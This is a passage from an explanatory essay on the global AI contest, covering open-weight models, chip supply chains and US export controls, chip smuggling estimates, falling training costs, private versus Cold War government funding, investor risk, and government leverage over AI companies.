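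K3's weights are free to download, but running the model costs money. Even at half a byte each, its 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes, so a user would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold them. A university or a small government agency is more likely to choose a smaller model or pay a company to run K3. Price matters to these users, and the Chinese price advantage has shrunk. In July, K3 cost an average of 94 cents per task in tests by Artificial Analysis (2026), slightly less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By December, Huxiu reports, Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored higher and cost $1.01.

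Knowledge also flows from China to the West. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs, but the Beijing company Moonshot allows it for Kimi, whose weights are open. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, points out that a Western laboratory legally learned from Kimi when it built its model Inkling. If Kimi learned from Claude, some of Claude's ability may have returned to the West through Kimi.

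A country that relies on open weights can keep every model it has downloaded, and no foreign government can switch them off. But it depends on foreign companies to release new ones, and they may stop. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published a defence of open models in 2024, but by early 2026 his company was reportedly preparing to keep its new generation closed, at least at first. If the leading Chinese companies did the same, China's lag behind the United States would not necessarily change, but most other countries would start to fall further behind both countries.

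## Does the need for chips limit the spread of AI?

The main objection to Horowitz's claim that AI is software is that building it requires chips. A country that could no longer download the latest models would have to train its own. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make and few countries have in large numbers.

### The supply chain and its weak points

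An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die is a piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit next to it and supply data fast enough to keep the die busy. Nvidia's Blackwell chip, for example, joins two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory in one package.

Different companies carry out each step of making an AI chip. Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the logic dies. TSMC uses lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon to form circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of these machines. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea make much of the memory. Another plant then joins the logic dies and the memory. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through this step in Taiwan, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026).

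A government can block a rival at several of these points. The United States restricts China's access to finished chips, HBM and lithography machines. The limits on lithography may last longest, because China would have to develop its own very complex machines, and Epoch AI doubts it will do so before 2030. Without the restricted machines, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, can fit about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million in the process TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

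China can also block supplies. According to Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China*, China has some 90 per cent of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors and supplies more than 5 per cent of the equipment and materials that American chip makers buy. But China has more to lose from a general disruption. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in the chip supply as the United States.

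### Who has the compute

Epoch AI estimates, largely from customs records, that about 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10 per cent in China (including the chips China makes itself) and about 18 per cent in all other countries. The American share reportedly rose to 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China has about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weak.

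Ownership is even more concentrated. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, China's share would be nearly 8 per cent. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent.

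A large training run also needs many chips in one place, or in a few places linked by very fast connections. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power.) Horinger has only 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

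The 18 per cent outside the two countries may not be enough for several more contestants. The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, as Poleg shows in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* with data from Epoch AI. Some of the chips in other countries belong to American companies, and much of their computing time goes to running existing models. A government that wants more chips also has to compete with very large buyers for scarce supplies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a supply chain under increasing strain.

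### American controls since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Nvidia stayed within the rules' performance limits by designing slower chips for Chinese customers, such as the one DeepSeek used for R1. The Commerce Department extended the rules to cover the slower chips in October 2023 and added high-bandwidth memory in December 2024.

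In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which went much further than the earlier controls. It would have required licences for exports of advanced chips to every country, and companies had until 15 May to comply, according to GAO, the congressional audit office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers: eighteen close allies could buy almost freely, most other countries faced a cap, and China remained shut out. It also covered the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more arithmetic operations. The earlier controls were mainly about China, but this rule would have let Washington influence how many other countries could compete.

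In May 2025, after protests from companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule would harm relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and trade risks. After that, most countries could buy as many chips as they could afford and find.

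Controls on China also loosened for a time. On 15 January 2026, the Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Its notice in the Federal Register (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test the chips and limits a seller's shipments to China to half the number it has sold to American users. The US Treasury takes a 25 per cent cut, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Sales on that scale look unlikely, given Beijing's limits on imports.

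The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the renting of chips in data centres abroad, which had usually been legal for Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold in the government's unit of processing power, which works out at about 760 H100s. Online shops and social networks may still rent more than that to run their recommendation systems.

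The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because someone might send them on to China, but it exempts American buyers. It also formally repeals the Diffusion Rule. One large gap remains, since Chinese companies may legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis.

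### Effects and evasion

Export controls have probably reduced China's compute, but nobody knows exactly how much. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them, so their reliance on weaker chips is good evidence that the controls have had an effect. But Chinese companies also have less to spend. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so they would probably have bought fewer chips than the Americans even without the controls. The effects of the controls and of lower revenue are hard to separate, because a company short of chips can serve fewer paying customers.

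Smuggling suggests that the controls can be evaded but still matter, because people seldom smuggle what they can easily buy. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's compute. The range is wide because the evidence comes mainly from criminal indictments and press reports, which cover only discovered cases.

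Trade records are a partial way to check for chip smuggling into China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded sending only $0.6 billion. Nanos and colleagues found that China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China.

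Much of the mismatch with Taiwan's records has an innocent explanation. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export. The prices are more suspicious, because servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip industry, concludes that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is nearly nine times the power demand of the computing equipment at Horinger.

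The gap could still change a great deal. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It considers two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production.

| American policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows quickly |
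|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent compute from large American cloud companies | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Enforce controls strictly and stop H200 sales | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium Group expects something between the two policies. In its scenarios, strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage in 2030 if Chinese factories do badly, but adds much less if they do well. The controls might even help those factories, as Nvidia's Jensen Huang has argued, by giving Chinese customers no choice but to buy Chinese chips.

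### China's own chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is still far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, against 5.9 million chips from Nvidia. Huawei's most powerful chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of an Nvidia H100. Huawei's output for the year would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power.

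Memory is the main obstacle for now. About half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory that China can make in large quantities. Another 430,000 use foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier. Epoch AI thinks Chinese factories can supply enough HBM for only about 240,000 chips this year. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. After that, memory should become less scarce, and the weakness of the chips themselves will matter more.

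Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips, with 384 in one of its systems compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Developers also find the software for Chinese chips less reliable than Nvidia's. But the Chinese delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. If Meituan is right, Chinese chips are already good enough for large training runs, and China's main problem is that it has too few of them.

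### The same result from less compute

Better methods make chips less of a limit on the spread of AI, because they reduce the number needed for a given result. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured it for AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition program. By 2019, developers could train an equally accurate program with one forty-fourth of the computation, as efficiency had doubled every 16 months.

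Progress now seems to be much faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) placed old and new models on one scale, much as Epoch AI's index does, even if the models had never taken the same test. It estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls about sixfold a year, which means it halves in less than five months. Suppose that reaching a certain level takes 10²⁶ operations today. At that rate, it would take a sixth of that after one year and a thirty-sixth after two. The table also shows how long the training would take on 10,000 H100s and on 760, the new American limit for renting to Chinese companies. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum.

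| When training starts | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 H100s | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | 290 days | More than 10 years |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 48 days | 21 months |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 8 days | 3½ months |

A limit on chips that makes a training run infeasible today may therefore only delay the same run two years from now. Holding a country to a fixed number of chips can still keep it behind the frontier, because the best models will have improved too, but it can't keep the country from any particular capability for long.

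The same arithmetic helps explain why an American advantage of about seven to one in compute has left China only three to nine months behind. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If methods also improve sixfold a year, what a country can do with its chips grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present level in about nine months. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the follower learns the new methods at once and uses the same share of its chips for training, and because sixfold is an average that may not hold for every skill.

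Using AI is getting cheaper even faster. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Some falls are much faster than this average. In January 2025, a score of 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost four hundredths of a cent, a 750-fold fall. Earlier estimates also varied widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

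The 13-fold figure refers to the cost of running a finished model, while the sixfold figure refers to the computation needed to train one. A developer pays for training once, but running the model costs money each time it answers a question. This second cost falls when developers fit the same ability into a smaller model, when chips improve, or when companies accept lower profits. A hospital in Kenya benefits from all of these changes even if no one in Kenya can train a model.

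### What the final training run leaves out

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan wrote that outsiders had usually overestimated the computation used and that better algorithms had contributed most to recent progress. The Diffusion Rule's control on weights, which started at 10²⁶ operations, would therefore not have applied to most of that year's Claude models.

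Compute still matters because the final training run is only a small part of the work. Kaplan called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On the assumptions in the table, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost about 140 million dollars at 2 dollars an hour. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Most of the rest presumably went on serving customers and on experiments. A rival that knew exactly what to do could repeat the final run for a small fraction of what Anthropic spent working it out.

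Anthropic supports chip controls, so readers might discount Kaplan's remark about the value of compute. His training figures are easier to believe because they make the frontier look cheaper to reach than supporters of the controls usually suggest.

### How many contestants at each level?

Horowitz's prediction depended on the price of training. That price has turned out to be very high for the newest capabilities but to fall quickly for older ones, so the number of competitors depends on the capability.

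Very few organizations can build the best current model, because doing so takes enough chips for years of experiments. So far only American companies and, some months behind them, Chinese ones have had enough. Many more organizations could reproduce an older result. If a training run costs $140 million today and better methods divide the cost by six each year, matching its result in two years will cost about $4 million, which a medium-sized company or a small government could afford. They would still need data, skilled staff and a description of the improved methods.

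In 2025, the best open-weight models that could run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. Billions of people could use such models, and so could armed groups that export rules are unlikely to stop. A model like this may be enough for an army that only needs to sort drone video, in which case dozens of countries can compete. But finding software flaws that nobody else can find may require the newest model, which would leave at most two serious contestants.

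Chips also affect how much a country can do with a model that everyone has. A country with seven times as much compute can run roughly seven times as many copies. For a task like translating documents, the extra copies soon stop being useful. They are more useful for searching millions of lines of a rival's code for weaknesses, because each copy can examine a different part.

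## Who pays for AI, and how does that differ from the Cold War?

Companies own most of the world's AI chips, which they bought with profits or investors' money. During the Cold War, governments paid for most of the technologies that mattered to their rivalry. A government that pays for a technology can usually decide what it is for and who else may have it. Investors mostly want a profit and may not care which country the customers live in.

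### When governments paid

In 1964 the US government paid for 67 per cent of American research and development (R&D), its highest share ever, while business paid for 31 per cent. By 2022 the government paid for 18 per cent and business for 75 per cent. These figures come from *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a federal agency.

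Most of the public money went to defence. Sargent and Gallo (2021), in *The Global Research and Development Landscape*, a study for Congress, calculated that American military R&D alone made up 36 per cent of the whole world's R&D in 1960. Three other figures in the study explain this one. The United States accounted for 69 per cent of the world's R&D, the federal government paid for 65 per cent of that, and 81 per cent of the federal money was for defence:

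0.69 × 0.65 × 0.81 ≈ 0.36

For 2019, the same calculation is 0.30 × 0.21 × 0.49 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 per cent. All three shares fell, and the federal share of American R&D fell most steeply. That share fell even though federal R&D more than doubled after inflation between 1960 and 2019, because business R&D grew more than 15-fold.

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $2.2 billion between 1942 and 1946. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* converts this to $22 billion in 2008 prices, or roughly $33 billion now if prices have since risen by half. It puts the Apollo programme at $98 billion in 2008 prices. The Planetary Society's *Artemis vs. Apollo* gives about $290 billion in 2025 prices for Apollo up to the first landing, and the society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*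 gives $338 billion for 13 years of Apollo and related projects. General inflation would raise the $98 billion to only about half of the society's lower figure, so the estimate depends heavily on the price index. Each programme took 0.4 per cent of American GDP in its most expensive year.

The government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the Apollo Moon landing, so neither had to succeed commercially. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with federal energy research, which had several, sometimes conflicting goals and had to produce things private buyers would want. In that respect, AI is more like energy research than Apollo.

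Government funding also made secrecy easier. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for the Manhattan Project while knowing almost nothing about it. By contrast, a company that sells shares to the public has to publish its accounts and describe its risks.

### GPS and the internet

Governments often paid for a technology before companies found commercial uses for it. The internet grew out of ARPANET, which the Pentagon's research agency began in 1969 to connect computers at universities and research institutes. The agency also paid for the common rules that let separate networks exchange data. The National Science Foundation later ran a faster network for universities, and commercial providers took over its traffic in 1995. Amazon and Google built their businesses on a system that taxpayers had supported for about 25 years.

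The Pentagon began developing GPS in 1973. Companies sold receivers, and later phones with maps, but they never had to pay for the satellites. Until May 2000 the government deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate than the military one, which it could do because it owned the system.

In the essay that CNAS reproduces, Horowitz gives GPS and the internet as examples of a Cold War pattern that AI has reversed. Companies now usually have the best models first, and the armed forces are among their customers. The reversal is less complete in basic science than in products. The federal government still paid for 34 per cent of American research in 2022, down from 45 per cent in 2010, according to NCSES figures that exclude development (turning findings into products). Public money also supported university research on AI for decades before it was profitable.

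### What the private totals include

Horowitz cited a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that private companies in North America invested $15 billion to $23 billion in AI in 2016. In April 2026, Kyle Chan told a congressional committee, in testimony published by Brookings, that Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion that year.

The two figures measure different things, so although the second is more than 30 times the first, they do not show that private investment grew more than 30-fold. McKinsey estimated investment in AI. Chan's figure is for capital spending by only four companies, meaning buildings, chips and other equipment that lasts for years. It includes Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud storage but leaves out most of what the companies pay their researchers.

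Capital spending by hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, has still grown very fast. A chart by the investment company Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows it rising from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, with a forecast of about $1.1 trillion for 2027. Fitzgerald (2026) found in *Follow the CAPEX* that the four companies Chan named spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

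By October the four companies planned to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the whole year. Amazon expected to spend the most, $220 billion, and Meta the least, $135 billion to $145 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, put the total at nearly three times the level of two years before. The companies plan to spend more than twice as much in one year as the United States spent on its whole lunar programme. Their spending equals more than 2 per cent of America's GDP of about $32 trillion, over five times Apollo's share at its peak, although some of the data centres are abroad.

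How much of this spending is for AI depends on the definition. Morales (2026) put AI spending up to July at more than $1 trillion in *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*. Fitzgerald's figure of over $2 trillion covers everything the four companies have ever spent on buildings and equipment.

Government spending is much smaller, even on generous assumptions. Americans spent $891.8 billion on R&D in 2022, according to NCSES's *Trends in U.S. R&D Performance and Funding*. The federal government funded 18 per cent of that, or about $160 billion, across all subjects. The four companies now spend that much on buildings and equipment in about ten weeks. Horowitz's ten-to-one ratio would fail on this measure only if Washington spent more than $73 billion a year on AI, which would require Congress to grant something close to the Pentagon's full request for AI and drones.

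AI developers also raise money directly from investors. In November, Anthropic's public share sale raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares to seven technology companies. Including the $65 billion it raised in May, the company took in almost $183 billion in six months, more than five times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The Irish Times' *Anthropic raises $81bn in record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The figure in its title is lower because the banks had not yet used their option to buy more shares.

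Adding these sums to the capital spending of Google or Amazon would count some of the money twice. Anthropic uses much of its money to rent data centres, and the rent helps their owners pay for building them.

### State and private money in China

Chinese companies spend far less on AI than American ones. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025.

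Public funds make up only a little of the difference. China's new national venture capital guidance fund has a target of $138 billion and a term of 20 years. In a guidance fund, the state puts in part of the money, tries to attract other investors, and steers the whole sum towards industries it favours. Beijing expected local governments and private investors to contribute to this one. If the fund reached its target and invested evenly over that term, it would provide about $7 billion a year, shared among robotics, other kinds of AI and several other industries.

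The table compares the yearly averages. The figures for the Manhattan Project and the lunar programme allow for inflation.

| Programme or investor | Total | Period | Average a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About $33 billion | 1942–1946 | $7 billion |
| US lunar programme | $338 billion | 13 years | $26 billion |
| Four US companies, all capital spending | $720–740 billion | 2026 | $730 billion |
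| Alibaba, AI investment | Over $53 billion | 3 years | $18 billion |
| Chinese guidance fund, several industries | $138 billion | 20 years | $7 billion |

Some local governments in China have also helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data, and several cities give start-ups vouchers for computing time. This support is hard to price, and nobody has a reliable total for it.

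The Chinese state matters most in semiconductors, where the Cold War pattern is stronger than in Chinese AI models. Chan calls the effort to make chips without foreign suppliers "Manhattan Project-like". The government supports makers of chip-making equipment and calls for "extraordinary measures" in its latest five-year plan, while Huawei coordinates the work of many factories. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips. In 2025, Chinese companies had nearly 41 per cent. Public money probably contributed to this change, but so did the American controls.

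A Chinese company can be private in much the same sense as an American one. Alibaba has shareholders around the world and earns its money from online shopping and cloud services. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which paid for its research. But Chinese start-ups are more likely than American ones to have a local government as a shareholder, which may care more about factories and jobs in its city than about profit. Counting all of a guidance fund as state money exaggerates the state's role. Counting only the treasury's contribution understates it, because officials choose the industries for the whole fund.

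The American government also has a financial interest in the AI industry. It took a stake of about 10 per cent in the chip maker Intel in August 2025, and it takes a share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Still, neither the American nor the Chinese government pays for most of its country's frontier models, whereas both superpowers paid for their rockets during the Cold War.

### Investors elsewhere

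Rich countries without frontier laboratories often invest in American ones. MGX, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi, and Japan's SoftBank were among the first investors in Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI announced in January 2025. An investment arm of Taiwan's TSMC was one of the seven companies that bought shares in Anthropic. This money strengthens existing competitors without creating new ones. The investors may gain some influence or early access to compute, but investing alone does not give them the skill to train a frontier model.

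Europe has tried to support its own companies. In September 2025 France's Mistral raised €1.7 billion, most of it from the Dutch company ASML. That was about a sixtieth of what Anthropic received from its share sales in November 2026. The European Union announced a plan in 2025 to attract €200 billion of AI investment, mostly from private companies. The plan included €20 billion for very large data centres, to be spent over several years, which is far less than Meta's capital spending for 2026 alone.

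*Global R&D and a New Era of Alliances*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, argues that looking only at the United States and China misses the growth of R&D elsewhere. It points out that the United States and its allies together pay for most of the world's R&D. This is a good argument against treating China as the inevitable winner of a two-sided contest, but a weaker one for there being many contestants in frontier AI, because total R&D includes spending in fields such as drugs and cars that does not go towards training language models.

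### More contestants, but few at the frontier

Private investment increases the number of competitors in two main ways. Companies want as many customers as possible, so they sell their products abroad unless a government stops them. OpenAI has a commercial reason to sell its models in France, whereas the United States had no reason to sell France its Moon rocket. Large profits also attract new companies. Sargent and Gallo explain that commercial markets lead investors to back new entrants, while established companies put some of their revenue into the next generation of products.

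Private investment has produced several rival AI companies within the United States, whereas Apollo was a single programme. Some also own shares in others. Google and Microsoft both bought shares in Anthropic in November, although Google sells models that compete with Anthropic's Claude. A government would find it hard to decide which company was competing on its behalf.

The cost of staying at the frontier has the opposite effect. To match even Meta, a country would need about $140 billion a year, and it would still have to find the chips and engineers.

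Investment also gives companies different goals from a government's. A state in an arms race might fund an unprofitable system because it would be useful in a war. A company has to find customers, and most of them are not armies. If a better coding assistant earns more than better software for controlling drones, investors will fund the coding assistant. The military may still benefit as a side effect, since a model that writes good code can also help with hacking.

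### If investors withdraw

A company that needs new money every few months has to worry about what investors think of caution. Technology shares fell on 14 September 2026 after AI executives called for a slower pace. *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 147 points. That was well under 1 per cent, so the episode is weak evidence that investors punish restraint.

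Much larger falls came in November. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) linked the fall on 5 November to the elections two days earlier, when many voters rejected data centres. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the companies in the Nasdaq 100 were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in market value. Investors feared that the Democrats' victory would slow data-centre construction, and they doubted that AI would earn enough to justify its cost. Higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller companies to borrow.

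These smaller companies suffered most. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, two "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips), had by then lost at least half their value since 6 October. The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default rose to a record. Shares in Amazon and Alphabet, which have large profits from other businesses, fell by only about 2 per cent that day.

Investors were still backing the AI companies they expected to survive, but not the others. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company completed its sale even though Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value that week. If this continued, there would be fewer serious American competitors, but the strongest might have more money and fewer rivals for chips.

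A week later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) described a larger danger, calling AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Anthropic's share sale is an example of circular financing. Nvidia, Google and other suppliers bought its shares, and Anthropic spends heavily on computing that runs on their chips or in their data centres. If demand for AI fell, Nvidia could lose sales to Anthropic and money on its Anthropic shares at the same time.

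The financing is opaque partly because large companies often don't borrow directly. A separate company may borrow to build a data centre while the technology company promises to lease it or guarantees some of the debt. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England put the hyperscalers' debts and commitments of this kind at over $4 trillion. The Bank expected them to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, and to need still more financing in 2027.

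The bonds equal about two-fifths of the four companies' capital spending, although the Bank may count a slightly different group. Most of the rest presumably comes from profits, so construction would slow but not stop if the companies could no longer sell bonds. The Bank found that the market falls had done little damage elsewhere so far, but it warned of a more severe shock in which investors who lost money on AI shares would have to sell other assets, including government bonds.

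Borrowing for AI may also make further borrowing more expensive. The Bank thinks this demand for capital could be raising interest rates around the world. Higher rates hurt the neoclouds first, and then governments and companies elsewhere trying to build their own data centres. A boom in American AI can therefore make it harder for other countries to enter the contest, even if nobody intends that.

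A collapse in investment would probably slow progress at the frontier before it affected older capabilities. Existing data centres would keep running, and nobody could withdraw open-weight models already downloaded. Creditors of bankrupt companies could sell their chips cheaply, which might help smaller laboratories for a time. New training runs and the next generation of data centres would suffer most. UBS, a Swiss bank, estimated that pauses in construction put at risk about 30 per cent of the capacity due for completion in the United States in 2028. Losing that much of one year's additions would shrink America's lead over China in compute but not eliminate it.

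China might gain some ground, because public funds do not have to follow share prices. But its leading developers also depend on private capital, and they learn from American models, so slower American progress would give them fewer new methods to copy. It is therefore unclear whether the gap between the two countries would shrink much.

Washington could replace some of the lost investment, though replacing all of it would cost the equivalent of more than 70 per cent of the Pentagon's 2026 budget. Public money is not necessarily more permanent. NASA's budget peaked in the mid-1960s and was already falling before anyone landed on the Moon. In its 1973 proposal, NASA wrote of Apollo that "FY 1974 funding is not required." Congress could end the programme because the United States had reached its goal. If Congress took over the financing of AI, it would first have to decide what the money was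 for.

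## How much control do governments have over AI firms?

A government can try to direct AI companies even if it does not fund them. If American and Chinese companies do what their governments want, a contest among a dozen companies is in effect a contest between two states, but companies that can refuse are competing for their own aims.

### The race among companies

AI companies compete hard with others in their own country. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 most threatened Google, whose headquarters are about an hour's drive away. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, ten weeks later and merged its two AI laboratories in April 2023, though no government had asked either company to hurry.

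Companies in this race want customers, revenue and skilled staff, and these aims can conflict with a government's. A company gains users by releasing a model early, while an intelligence agency might prefer to keep the model's abilities secret. Staff have unusual power because few people can do the work. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI's researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. Researchers with such offers can refuse military work they object to.

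Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview, its model for finding software flaws, shows how much a company can decide by itself. Anthropic briefed senior officials before giving outsiders access, but it chose the first partners itself. A government that had built such a model in its own laboratory would have been unlikely to let a contractor choose them.

### What the US government can do

The American government has several ways to influence AI companies, and it has used some much more than others.

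| Means | What it allows | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Paying for a service and negotiating its terms | Common |
| Exclusion from procurement | Keeping a supplier out of military systems | Against Anthropic since March 2026 |
| Export licences | Deciding which foreign customers may buy | For chips since 2022; a rule on model weights never took effect |
| Defense Production Act | Making companies accept and prioritise defence orders | Reports on large training runs in 2023; a threat against Anthropic in 2026 |
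| Release controls | Blocking a dangerous model | None; bills in Congress |

Export licences have probably had the widest effect, but they limit whom a company may sell to, not what it builds. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, could go further. President Biden used it to make developers report on their largest training runs, but President Trump dropped that requirement in 2025. It is less clear whether the act would let a president make a company change its product, for example by retraining a model to accept orders it now refuses.

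Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. These powers would mostly let the government stop or slow a company, and would not let it decide what the company researches.

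### From Google's refusal to the $200 million agreements

The first big test was Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for sorting drone video, on which Google was a contractor. In spring 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter saying the company should not be in the business of war, and some resigned. That June, Google told its staff it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

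Google was able to withdraw from Maven, and the government did not try to force it to stay, but its withdrawal did not stop the programme. Other companies took over the work, including Palantir, which makes data-analysis software, and Maven grew into a system that helps commanders choose targets.

Most AI companies did not share the protesters' view. In *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed business decision-makers at AI firms, who generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer and disliked its contracting rules more than its purposes. But their views may differ from those of employees like the ones who protested at Google.

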